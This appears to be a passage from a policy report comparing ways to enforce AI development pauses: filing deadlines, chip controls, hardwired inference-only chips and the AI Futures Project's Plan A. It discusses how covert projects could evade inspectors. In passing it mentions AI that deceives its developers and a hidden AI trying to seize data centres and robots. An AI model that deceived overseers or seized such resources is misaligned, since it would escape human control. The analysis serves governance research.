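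The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how such a deadline works between states. Article III requires each country to declare, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, whether it has chemical weapons, where they are and how many. Inspectors then visit the declared sites and check the inventory. A late declaration is easy to prove, but an incomplete one is much harder. When Libya joined in 2004, it declared a stock of mustard agent, which inspectors verified. They did not discover that Muammar Gaddafi's government had kept back additional mustard-filled shells, which a new government declared in 2011 after his fall.

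Countries may also amend their declarations, and Syria has amended its 2013 declaration many times. Amendments allow honest corrections, but they also let a country that is about to be caught cheating call the hidden items an oversight. An agreement on chips could limit this abuse by waiving penalties only for corrections made before an inspector asks about the site.

### Registering a run

Registering training runs gives inspectors a record to compare with what they find. If a data centre is running a large job that matches no entry on the register, they can ask about it without first working out whether it is dangerous. They must still verify that each registered run is no larger than declared and that nobody is running an unregistered one elsewhere.

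An early registration date gives officials more time to prepare but encourages speculative entries. A company that isn't sure what it will want to train next year has an incentive to register several runs at the largest permitted size. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem at factories that handle certain weapon precursors in quantity. Governments declare the coming year's planned activities 60 days before the year begins, and can add others up to five days before those activities start. A register of training runs could work the same way, with a fee for each entry to discourage speculative ones.

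*Rolling Thresholds* would require developers to predict a model's behaviour as well as its size in their plans. The paper expects this to favour developers who understand their models over those who rely on trial and error. But vague predictions are easier to fulfil, so the regulator would have to reject plans that rely on them.

### The dates already in law

European and New York law already contain reporting deadlines, but none of them makes a developer wait for permission to train. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring run registration. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the compute threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. Companies allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold,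 according to the Act's recital 112, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The notice must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to calculate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

An eight-month run that reaches $10^{26}$ FLOP at a steady rate would pass the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ after about 24 days. Even if the company claimed it had not known in advance that the run would pass the threshold, the Commission should hear of the run within about 38 days of its start. That delay is short enough for a yearly schedule but long for an eight-week pause.

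Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later reinforcement learning, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, owners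 and contacts, so it registers the company and not the training run. New York opened a website for these filings in November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Law | What the developer sends | Deadline | What an official must show to prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Two weeks after it passes the threshold or the developer knows it will | When the run passed the threshold, or when staff knew it would |
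| EU code of practice | Safety report on the model | Before it goes on the market | The release date |
| RAISE Act | Company disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | That the company does one of these in the state |
| RAISE Act | Public transparency report | On or before release | The release date |
| RAISE Act | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, unless the state agrees another schedule | That the company made an assessment and did not send a summary |
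| RAISE Act | Report of a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | When staff had enough facts to believe it had happened |

Officials can check a release date on the company's website. The two-week and 72-hour limits are harder to enforce because their start depends on what a company's staff knew, which an official would have to reconstruct from budgets, chip reservations and internal messages. A submission date like 30 June avoids this problem because the regulator knows when it received the model.

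The laws differ most on models that companies keep to themselves. The AI Act doesn't cover models used for research and development before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. So a company that never meant to sell a model could argue that it had nothing to notify. New York does require summaries that cover internal use, but under current guidance they are due 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a company misused a model during an eight-week pause that began on 1 January, the summary for that quarter wouldn't be due until 30 April, about two months after the pause ended. The incident deadline wouldn't help much either, because it covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that dangerously deceive their developers,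 and a secret training run that goes to plan involves none of these.

The penalties are also too small to enforce a pause. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. These sums may be enough to make a developer file a form, but they are negligible to a frontier company.

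A bill introduced in October 2026 would go further. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, reports that developers would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, and report within 72 hours any significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. State officials could limit the compute a company uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. These provisions would apply even to a model that a company never submits to anyone. But to prove that a report was late, officials would have to show when the model's abilities had increased significantly, and the company would usually be the first to measure that. The bill would therefore require state-licensed examiners to check the company's risk assessments.

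## The case for a long halt enforced through control of chips

Yearly caps, filing deadlines and audits all depend on companies continuing to report, inspectors continuing to look, and officials acting on what they find. Supporters of a halt lasting ten years or more doubt that this would continue for so long. They would rather remove the chips that make forbidden training possible, or put them where rival governments can watch them.

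Company promises are the least durable part of a long halt. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Governments may keep their promises for longer, but the United States holds at least two presidential elections in any ten-year period, and a new president might not share the previous one's fear of AI.

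Audits have a similar problem because small risks add up. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody starts a serious covert run and the inspectors miss it. Over an eight-week pause the chance is below 1%. Over ten years it is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The 5% figure is invented, and inspectors might improve with practice. But a violator has ten years to build a hidden site, and better training methods reduce the number of chips it needs. If the chips can't train models at all, a lapse by the inspectors matters much less.

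### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which a thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach in about a month. Developers have already passed this limit with models that were only near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP). The ban covers new training, so people could keep using today's models. The parties could also change the thresholds later.

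To enforce these limits, the countries in the agreement would find existing AI chips, move them to monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find the chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data and whistleblowers with challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. Consolidating the chips makes later monitoring easier, since inspectors can watch a limited number of large sites more closely than thousands of server rooms.

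An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but the two countries would also check each other independently. This arrangement suits governments that don't trust each other. A council of two can also change the rules quickly when the technology changes, though it has no third member to break a tie.

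Scher and colleagues want both the United States and China to join the halt because neither could stop alone for long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, which is close to the estimate in the MIRI draft. If only those two countries stopped, Scher and colleagues think the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American companies closely. That estimate supports a slowdown, but a 14-month lead wouldn't cover a ten-year halt. It also suggests that a covert developer would progress more slowly during a halt, with nobody ahead to copy.

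The agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests further checks at monitored data centres. Software could confirm that a training run uses only algorithms that are already known or are unrelated to frontier AI. This would help against a developer that worked out a new method on a small secret cluster and then tried to use it in a larger run on declared chips. Classifiers could also scan the prompts and outputs of any model that could do the banned research itself.

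Scanning everyone's prompts to enforce a research ban would be very intrusive, and it would still miss people who work with pencil and paper. So people are likely to evade the research limits more than the chip limits, and the research limits matter more the longer the halt lasts.

Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages because they accept that the political will for it does not exist today. Much of the order depends on what inspectors need. They have to count a country's chips before they can tell whether it has moved all of them to monitored sites, and most of the chips have to be in those sites before either side can trust that the other has stopped training. A government that halted training before the count would be relying on the other side's promise in the meantime.

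If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would first impose the sanctions and visa bans already described and cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. If that failed, they would disrupt its AI project. These threats are credible against a country that imports its chips. If the United States or China cheated, the other's most likely response would be to start training again. This deters cheating only if the honest side finds out early enough to catch up. The violator's breakout time, which is how long it needs to get from the permitted level to a dangerous capability, therefore matters more than the list of sanctions.

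### Putting the pause in the hardware

A monitored data centre full of ordinary AI chips could start a forbidden run the day after the inspectors left. A 2025 plan for a global "Compute Pause Button" would reduce this risk by building some controls into the hardware, including tamper-proof caps on FLOP, model locks, and offline licences. Regulators would also set rules and keep records of chips, components and users. When the pause ended, governments could lift the caps. However, a state that had the chips could spend years trying to defeat these hardware controls, and if it succeeded, it would immediately have a large training fleet.

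In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" that would replace the chips used to train frontier models. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, explained the proposal in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run an existing model but are of no practical use for training a new one. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived.

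The public would keep its chatbots, and companies could keep selling access to approved models. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other has paused. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining.

### What makes a chip unfit for training

Inference only passes data forwards through the model. In training, the chip also works backwards through it to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. The chips in a large run must then share their results before any of them can take the next step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

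A designer could make training harder by slowing the links between chips and by leaving out much of their arithmetic capacity. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, found that generating text takes a lot of memory and very little arithmetic, so a standard AI chip uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity for this task. A chip with far less arithmetic capacity could generate text almost as fast, though it would be slower at reading long prompts and much slower at training.

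But a state could still train on slow chips by using many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort, and cites a blog post about doing this with Amazon's Inferentia. Future inference chips would have to be designed to be bad at training. Some existing designs may already qualify, for instance because they perform operations in an inflexible order.

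The strictest option is to build one model's weights into a chip's circuits. Training works by changing weights, and weights that are part of the wiring can't be changed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an existing chip of this kind, the Taalas HC1, which has ten times the performance of a GPU. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese researchers, proposes another design.

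Fixed weights would also prevent a violator from using inference chips for most of the computation in reinforcement learning, which goes into generating attempts at tasks. If the chips accepted any model, a large fleet of them could generate the attempts while a small hidden stock of training chips updated the model. The updated weights would have to be loaded onto the inference chips after every round or so, which fixed-weight chips don't allow. Chips that run only approved models would also prevent this, but only as long as the software or circuitry that checks for approval can't be bypassed. A fixed-weight chip could still produce data from its own model for a hidden cluster to train on, so inspectors couldn't ignore the outputs entirely.

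AI systems could still become more capable under these measures. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a model trained below $10^{25}$ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if its user uses enough compute on inference, by having it reason at length or try a problem many times. This would be easier if fast, cheap inference chips were widespread. The governments would have to approve models that remain safe with far more inference than anyone gives them now, and they would have to judge this at the start of a ten-year commitment to those models.

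### Why governments could police the supply chain

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Each machine ships in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint ran in English. A LessWrong post, *AI breakout time*, adds that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. Anyone else who wanted to build such machines would also have to develop cutting-edge optics and lasers, and governments could watch the suppliers of those too.

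These machines also print chips for phones and laptops, so governments couldn't simply switch them off. Two later steps are more specific to AI: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites evidence that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's output of each in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Inspectors at packaging plants and memory factories would therefore mostly see AI chips, while inspectors at a processor factory would have to pick them out from many others.

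American export controls, which began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, give some idea of how well chip controls work in practice. Many Chinese developers responded by renting computing power abroad, especially in South-east Asia (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires some of these overseas data centres to get a licence. According to a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

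The same controls have also had gaps. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports on a study by the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, which examined published model weights for traces of the hardware that had set their starting values. It concluded that four Chinese companies had trained six recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It can't show where the chips were, so some of these companies may have rented them abroad rather than smuggled them in. Either way, the controls did not prevent the training of two models that needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months.

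The export controls had a gap for rented computing and were aimed at a country that opposed them. A halt that China joined should do better on both counts. But the controls are pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips, which would weaken the foreign chokepoints. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether its systems can sustain long training runs. Fithian thinks China is still far from having a complete domestic supply chain. If he is right, governments still have some time to use the chokepoints, but they can't count on them in ten years unless the agreement also covers Chinese factories.

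Access to chips can also be a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that comply with international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries similarly accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian technology. In a hardwired pause, governments could offer countries new inference-only chips in return for their old ones, which would give owners a reason to declare the old chips.

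### The cost of stopping chip production

The chip industry and its customers would lose a lot of money. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $700 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) quotes an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. The paper argues that investors priced these deals assuming rapid progress and will resist any slowdown.

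The best reply is that most of the demand is now for inference. Deloitte projected that inference would account for two thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from one third in 2023, according to Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware*. Normal Computing develops new kinds of AI chip, so it has an interest in the claim. If the figure is roughly right, the pause would eliminate perhaps a third of the demand for AI compute and change the kind of chip that serves the rest. Chips with built-in weights would also become a better investment, because buyers would no longer risk owning a chip for an outdated model within months.

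This reply probably understates the losses. Some customers are buying inference now because they expect better models soon, and chipmakers would have to abandon products they have spent years developing. Owners of existing data centres would want compensation for chips that still work. Developers of approved models, by contrast, would profit greatly because nobody could train a competing model. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge in Mint that these developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

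### The years when the old chips remain

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop. Until factories could make them in large numbers, the world would depend on the chips it already had, nearly all of which could be used for training. The pause would therefore be most vulnerable in its first years, when the stock of training chips was largest and the inspectors were least experienced.

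Governments could keep the old chips running and monitor them. Fithian suggests configuring them so that training is difficult, and inspectors could then check the configuration. Engineers are also working on ways to recognise training from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a sensor on the power supply that detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a test. The sensor can miss training, however, if the operator was already cheating when inspectors recorded the chip's normal behaviour.

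If neither side trusted such methods, the alternatives would be worse. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that states could let each other see everything their chips run, which would expose company and military secrets. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. That would be easy to verify, but it would end the income from inference that makes the hardwired pause affordable.

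Fithian argues that imperfect tools may be enough at first because a violation would have to be very large. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A government would find it hard to train on that many chips while pretending that they were serving customers.

This argument is good for training a new frontier model from scratch. As with a short pause, it is weaker for a developer that already has a frontier model and could go straight to reinforcement learning. So the first inspectors should probably spend more time on companies and agencies that hold the weights of a frontier model than on those that only hold chips.

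### Rising algorithmic efficiency

The authors of the hardwired pause think it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The effect of this is easy to estimate. Suppose that a dangerous model would take ten times as much computing as Astra, or a million of today's chips for five months. If better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a violator needs

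$$N = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{g^{\,t}}$$

chips for the same five months. The last column shows when this falls to 16, the number of H100s that the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring, if one treats all the chips as H100s.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 132,000 | 17,000 | 27 |
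| 2 times | 31,000 | 980 | 16 |
| 3 times | 4,100 | 17 | 10 |

Chip controls would be nearly useless after ten years at the threefold rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, but they could last for a generation at half that rate. The threefold figure comes from years in which researchers could test ideas on ever larger clusters. They couldn't do that under a halt, so progress should slow considerably, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers could still run small experiments on gaming hardware and use models on inference-only chips to generate ideas to try.

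This is the strongest reason for the research ban in the MIRI agreement, though the ban would be hard to enforce. A hardwired pause with no limits on research might last ten years, but its supporters would be relying on the rate in the first column. They can more safely claim an advantage over the rival plan to keep building ordinary computing during a slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that growth in computing during a pause lets a secret project reach the frontier sooner. Inference-only chips would let the industry grow without adding to the computing such a project could use.

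Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest keeping some training chips in internationally governed "preserves", where researchers could use them openly for declared scientific work. Safety researchers would benefit, but a preserve would also be the easiest place to discover more efficient methods, so its managers would have to decide which results to publish.

### What inspectors would have to verify

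Both designs start with a census of existing chips, in which even small errors matter. In a world with ten million AI chips, a census that missed 1% would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, about as many as OpenAI used for Astra. These chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but a government could collect them over the following years. Fithian expects tax and sales records to reveal most chips, because a business that doesn't declare expensive equipment loses large tax deductions. This method wouldn't work for an army or an intelligence agency, which doesn't pay tax.

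Inspectors would then have to monitor the supply chain for as long as the halt lasted. A checklist in Import AI includes watching for new chip factories, controlling equipment and materials, inspecting existing factories and being able to verifiably shut one down. For a hardwired pause, inspectors would also need to pick finished inference-only chips at random and have engineers try to train models on them, because a factory could build in a hidden training mode. When a country retired its old chips, someone would have to check their serial numbers against the census and watch the chips being destroyed.

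The MIRI agreement requires finer checks on how chips are used than the hardwired pause does. Its inspectors would look for training runs that a thousand chips could finish in a month, including runs on chips spread over several sites, and for forbidden research that might need no chips. The hardwired pause mainly has to prevent runs on hundreds of thousands of chips, at least in its early years. As training methods improved, the pause's inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, until they were doing much the same job as the MIRI agreement's inspectors.

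## The case for a slowdown in which declared computing keeps growing

A long halt freezes the most capable permitted models, which gives a hidden project time to catch up with them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, would keep raising the level a hidden project has to reach. It describes a deal in which the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to sites that both can inspect, publish much of their research, and let AI improve slowly as the stock of declared chips grows. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, wants development that might otherwise take a single year to take "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

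### How the deal would work

The plan is written as a year-by-year story. In the late 2020s, a US president decides that the country can't safely slow down alone and offers China a deal that works even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can watch the other. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects this search to find 98.5% of existing chips. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029 and later resumes under inspection.

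From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train new models under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. Until 2040, they use systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Companies would have to publish nearly all their training code and algorithms. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside the research data centres, which could send out only about one megabyte a second. At that speed, copying a ten-terabyte model would take almost four months. All outgoing data would also go into a public database. Publication is partly meant to reduce the reward for racing, because rivals could copy any new method at once. It would also let outsiders search the records for violations that a small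 team of auditors had missed. But a company could still profit from being first, and Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

Advocates of this slowdown prefer progress through more chips to progress through better algorithms because chips are easier to guard than algorithms. Extra chips also let developers use safer methods that need more computing. For example, governments could ban models that reason in a form humans can't read, and developers could make up the lost performance with larger training runs.

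### A hidden project with 0.25% of the chips

In the branch of the story where a covert project goes ahead, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project's share is

$$\frac{500{,}000}{200{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

About half of the world's computing goes to AI research and development, and the project has computing equal to 0.5% of that half. Its share should fall every year, because declared computing grows while inspectors at the factories make new chips hard to divert. The plan's central argument about cheating is that a government that cheated would therefore fall further behind the work it could have joined openly.

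How far behind depends on algorithms. Suppose the hidden project learns every new method immediately, and let $g$ again be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. To match what all the world's chips could have done in 2029, it has to make up a factor of 400, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 400}{\ln g}$$

years. That is about 15 years if $g$ is 1.5, nine if it is 2, and five and a half if it is 3. The group's own modelling, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, gives a hidden project more than a decade before it could gain a decisive advantage, which fits the slowest of these rates best.

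The calculation overstates the hidden project's disadvantage, since no single training run uses every chip in the world. If the largest open run used 5% of them, the hidden project would have to make up a factor of only 20. That would take about seven years at the slowest rate and less than three at the fastest. So the plan needs regulators to slow algorithmic progress as well as count chips, even though it requires companies to publish their algorithms.

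One of the authors has estimated how much would leak. About 67% of progress in algorithms and data would reach covert projects. The rest is harder to copy, such as huge libraries of training tasks or methods that work only on very large clusters. The author also expects security to protect 90% of the progress held in model weights. If half of all capability gains come from algorithms and data and half from training compute, the share of progress that a hidden project could use is

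$$0.5 \times 0.67 + 0.5 \times 0.10 \approx 38\%$$

If algorithms and data supplied 80% of the gains, the share would rise to about 56%. The same author estimates that sealing researchers and auditors inside the data centres would cut the original figure to about 7%, but outsiders could then no longer check whether the models were safe. The group accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

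### The same project under a halt

If everyone else had stopped training, 500,000 chips would probably be the largest training cluster in the world. That is about five times as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. If all the chips were equally fast, the project could repeat Astra's run in about a month and then continue past it. Astra's chips were probably faster than H100s, so repeating the run might take somewhat longer, but the project would have no competitors.

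The AI Futures Project makes the same point about a project with only 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but under a halt it might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold during the 2030s and come within a few years of automating AI research while governments were still negotiating how to restart. However, the group told a reader who preferred a halt that it wasn't obvious which plan would do better.

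The comparison is only about who would be ahead. A hidden project years behind could still lose control of a dangerous model, particularly if it was cutting corners to catch up. Plan A reduces the benefit of cheating more than it reduces the accidental harm that cheating could cause.

### The chips left over if the deal fails

The authors concede that all this computing, which they call "dry tinder", becomes dangerous if the deal collapses. If the stock of chips had grown tenfold and governments went back to racing, a training run that once took a year might take about five weeks. They accept that the world could then be in more danger than if it had never slowed down.

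Their remedy, which they call mutually assured compute destruction, is to build each side's new data centres where the other side could easily seize them. American ones would go in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its own site for long, but each could wreck its chips before the other captured them. If that happened, both countries would fall back on smaller reserves of chips, agreed in advance, that would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal.

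The location matters because a government might defend a data centre deep in its own territory, and its rival might then have to bomb it or decide that an attack wasn't worthwhile. If the data centre is next to the rival's border, the owner has a strong reason to destroy the chips itself. The reserves matter too, because a government that expected to be left with nothing would be more likely to fight.

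In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project doubts that either country would accept such an arrangement. By the 2030s much of each economy would run on these chips, and a government could threaten them during a dispute unrelated to AI. If China depended on them less than the United States did, it might even gain by triggering their destruction. The critic also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but nothing comparable would show that a rival's AI research had become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had.

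This seems to be a serious problem for deterrence. A government that destroys chips on suspicion of cheating will sometimes do so by mistake, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Destroying chips therefore works better after both sides accept that the deal is over than as a punishment for suspected violations.

### What the authors think could go wrong

One author estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or gets on course to do so. The same author cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years. Both figures are judgements, although the group has built models to inform them.

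If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a 50% risk over ten years would mean about 7% a year and 75% over twenty years. This helps explain why the authors want to use the time quickly. They also expect the deal to do more good if people can study AI systems close to the dangerous ones, which a halt at today's level would prevent.

A 20% risk is high for a project with 0.25% of the chips, and it already accounts for the chance that neither government attempts a covert project. If the chance of an attempt were 50%, the project would need about a 40% chance of success to produce that risk. On these estimates, limiting a covert project to a small share of the world's chips seems to be a weaker safeguard than the ratio implies.

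The author who gave the 20% figure thinks a well-executed ten-year Plan A has a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by crude compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. The 95% figure is conditional on governments following the path in the story, so it leaves out much of the risk that they won't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. The authors give only a 5–20% chance that anything like the plan happens.

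### Domestic versions

The rules that the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States alone would require a company to devote at least 70% of its computing to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for training and other capabilities research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of the company's computing for capabilities research would.

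Publication is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. A company that used the published share to improve its models would pay for all the computing and give the results to its competitors. It could ask auditors to let it withhold sensitive details from publication, such as a model's architecture, but the auditors would still see the full records. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to tolerate even if companies misused all of it, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. Companies might choose less useful safety experiments to avoid revealing their best methods.

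These floors are harder to audit than a short pause in which every chip serves customers, because some training is legal. They also let a cheat gain more from small measurement errors. A company that disguised capabilities research as customer service, using 5% of its computing, would double the amount it had for that research. Auditors who could measure each use only to within five percentage points would miss this.

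The group's alternative, the nine-month wait before a model may help with AI research, would have little effect while each new model sped up research only slightly, but much more once models could do most of the research themselves, which is when the group most wants to slow down. A fixed share of computing is weaker in this respect because it adds most of its extra time at lower levels of capability.

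To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would have to review what a model has been doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The group thinks they could learn to do this. But an engineer might use a new model to fix ordinary software that the research team also relies on, and it isn't clear whether that counts as helping with AI research. The group would prefer to allow exceptions for testing and safety work if companies didn't abuse them.

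The group thinks these rules could give the United States a year or so at most, because Chinese developers could keep training, while an international agreement could provide years or decades.

### The reply from those who would dismantle the chips

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't destroy the chip supply chain instead. They could scrap many of the existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines. The reader thought that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding all this and training cutting-edge models again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive the deal. Plan A, by contrast, would leave a huge stock of working chips unless both countries kept their promise to destroy them.

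The reader was also less worried about a hidden project under a halt than under Plan A. Countries that had blown up their own factories would take a violation very seriously, and the reader put the chance that spies would find a hidden project above 70%. Chips wear out, perhaps after about five years, and the project would have nowhere to buy replacements. Even if it built a very capable AI, that AI would have few computers or robots to use, whereas under Plan A it could try to take over part of an enormous network of data centres and an economy full of robots.

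The last point is a good answer to the 0.25% ratio, in which the open world's chips count only as competition. If a hidden AI could seize some of them, they would also be a target. But the open world would have much more capable AI to defend itself. The argument about spies is weaker, because a 70% chance of discovery leaves a 30% chance of having the world's only advanced AI, and some governments might take that chance.

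The reader's other objection was that governments are better at controlling machines than ideas. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its chatbot smoother, and perhaps smarter. American regulators spend months establishing what the technique did, and by then other companies have copied it. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If progress would otherwise be threefold a year, halving its speed would leave $g$ at about 1.7, and the hidden project would make up its 400-fold disadvantage in about 11 years. That is close to the length of the deal, so there would be little margin if regulators did worse.

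Another reader suggested restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would avoid building up a large stock of chips and would require much less policing of ideas, but a hidden project would have less declared computing to compete with.

### Who decides what to forbid

The plan has much less detail on how the two governments would agree on what to ban than on how they would monitor each other. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work. American officials consider this dangerous but Chinese officials don't, so the US president calls Xi Jinping, and the two argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

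The critic who doubted the destruction arrangement objects that treaties are normally meant to replace this sort of bargaining with agreed procedures. Without such procedures, a government would be making its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would settle disputes. One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better design, and still thought the plan was better than the current race.

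The reply has some merit, but the gap directly affects enforcement. Inspectors can report that a data centre is running a new kind of training, but they can't report a violation until the governments have decided whether that training is legal. A company that moves quickly may finish before then. It would be safer to forbid any new method until both governments approve it, though either government could then block research for its own advantage.

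Even good inspections would not settle which country should lead. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington may refuse these concessions. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would probably see it as containment. Plan A's authors think the country that is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, its interest would weaken and American interest might grow.

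### Checking a growing stock of chips

Inspectors would need to take a census of existing chips and track new ones, as they would under a halt. They would also have to keep monitoring the research data centres, where training is legal, to confirm that every run stayed under the capability ceiling and used only permitted methods. They would check that chips at the inference data centres ran only approved models. Enforcement would also have to include protecting models from theft, because a hidden project with a stolen model would benefit from training that it lacked the computing to do itself.

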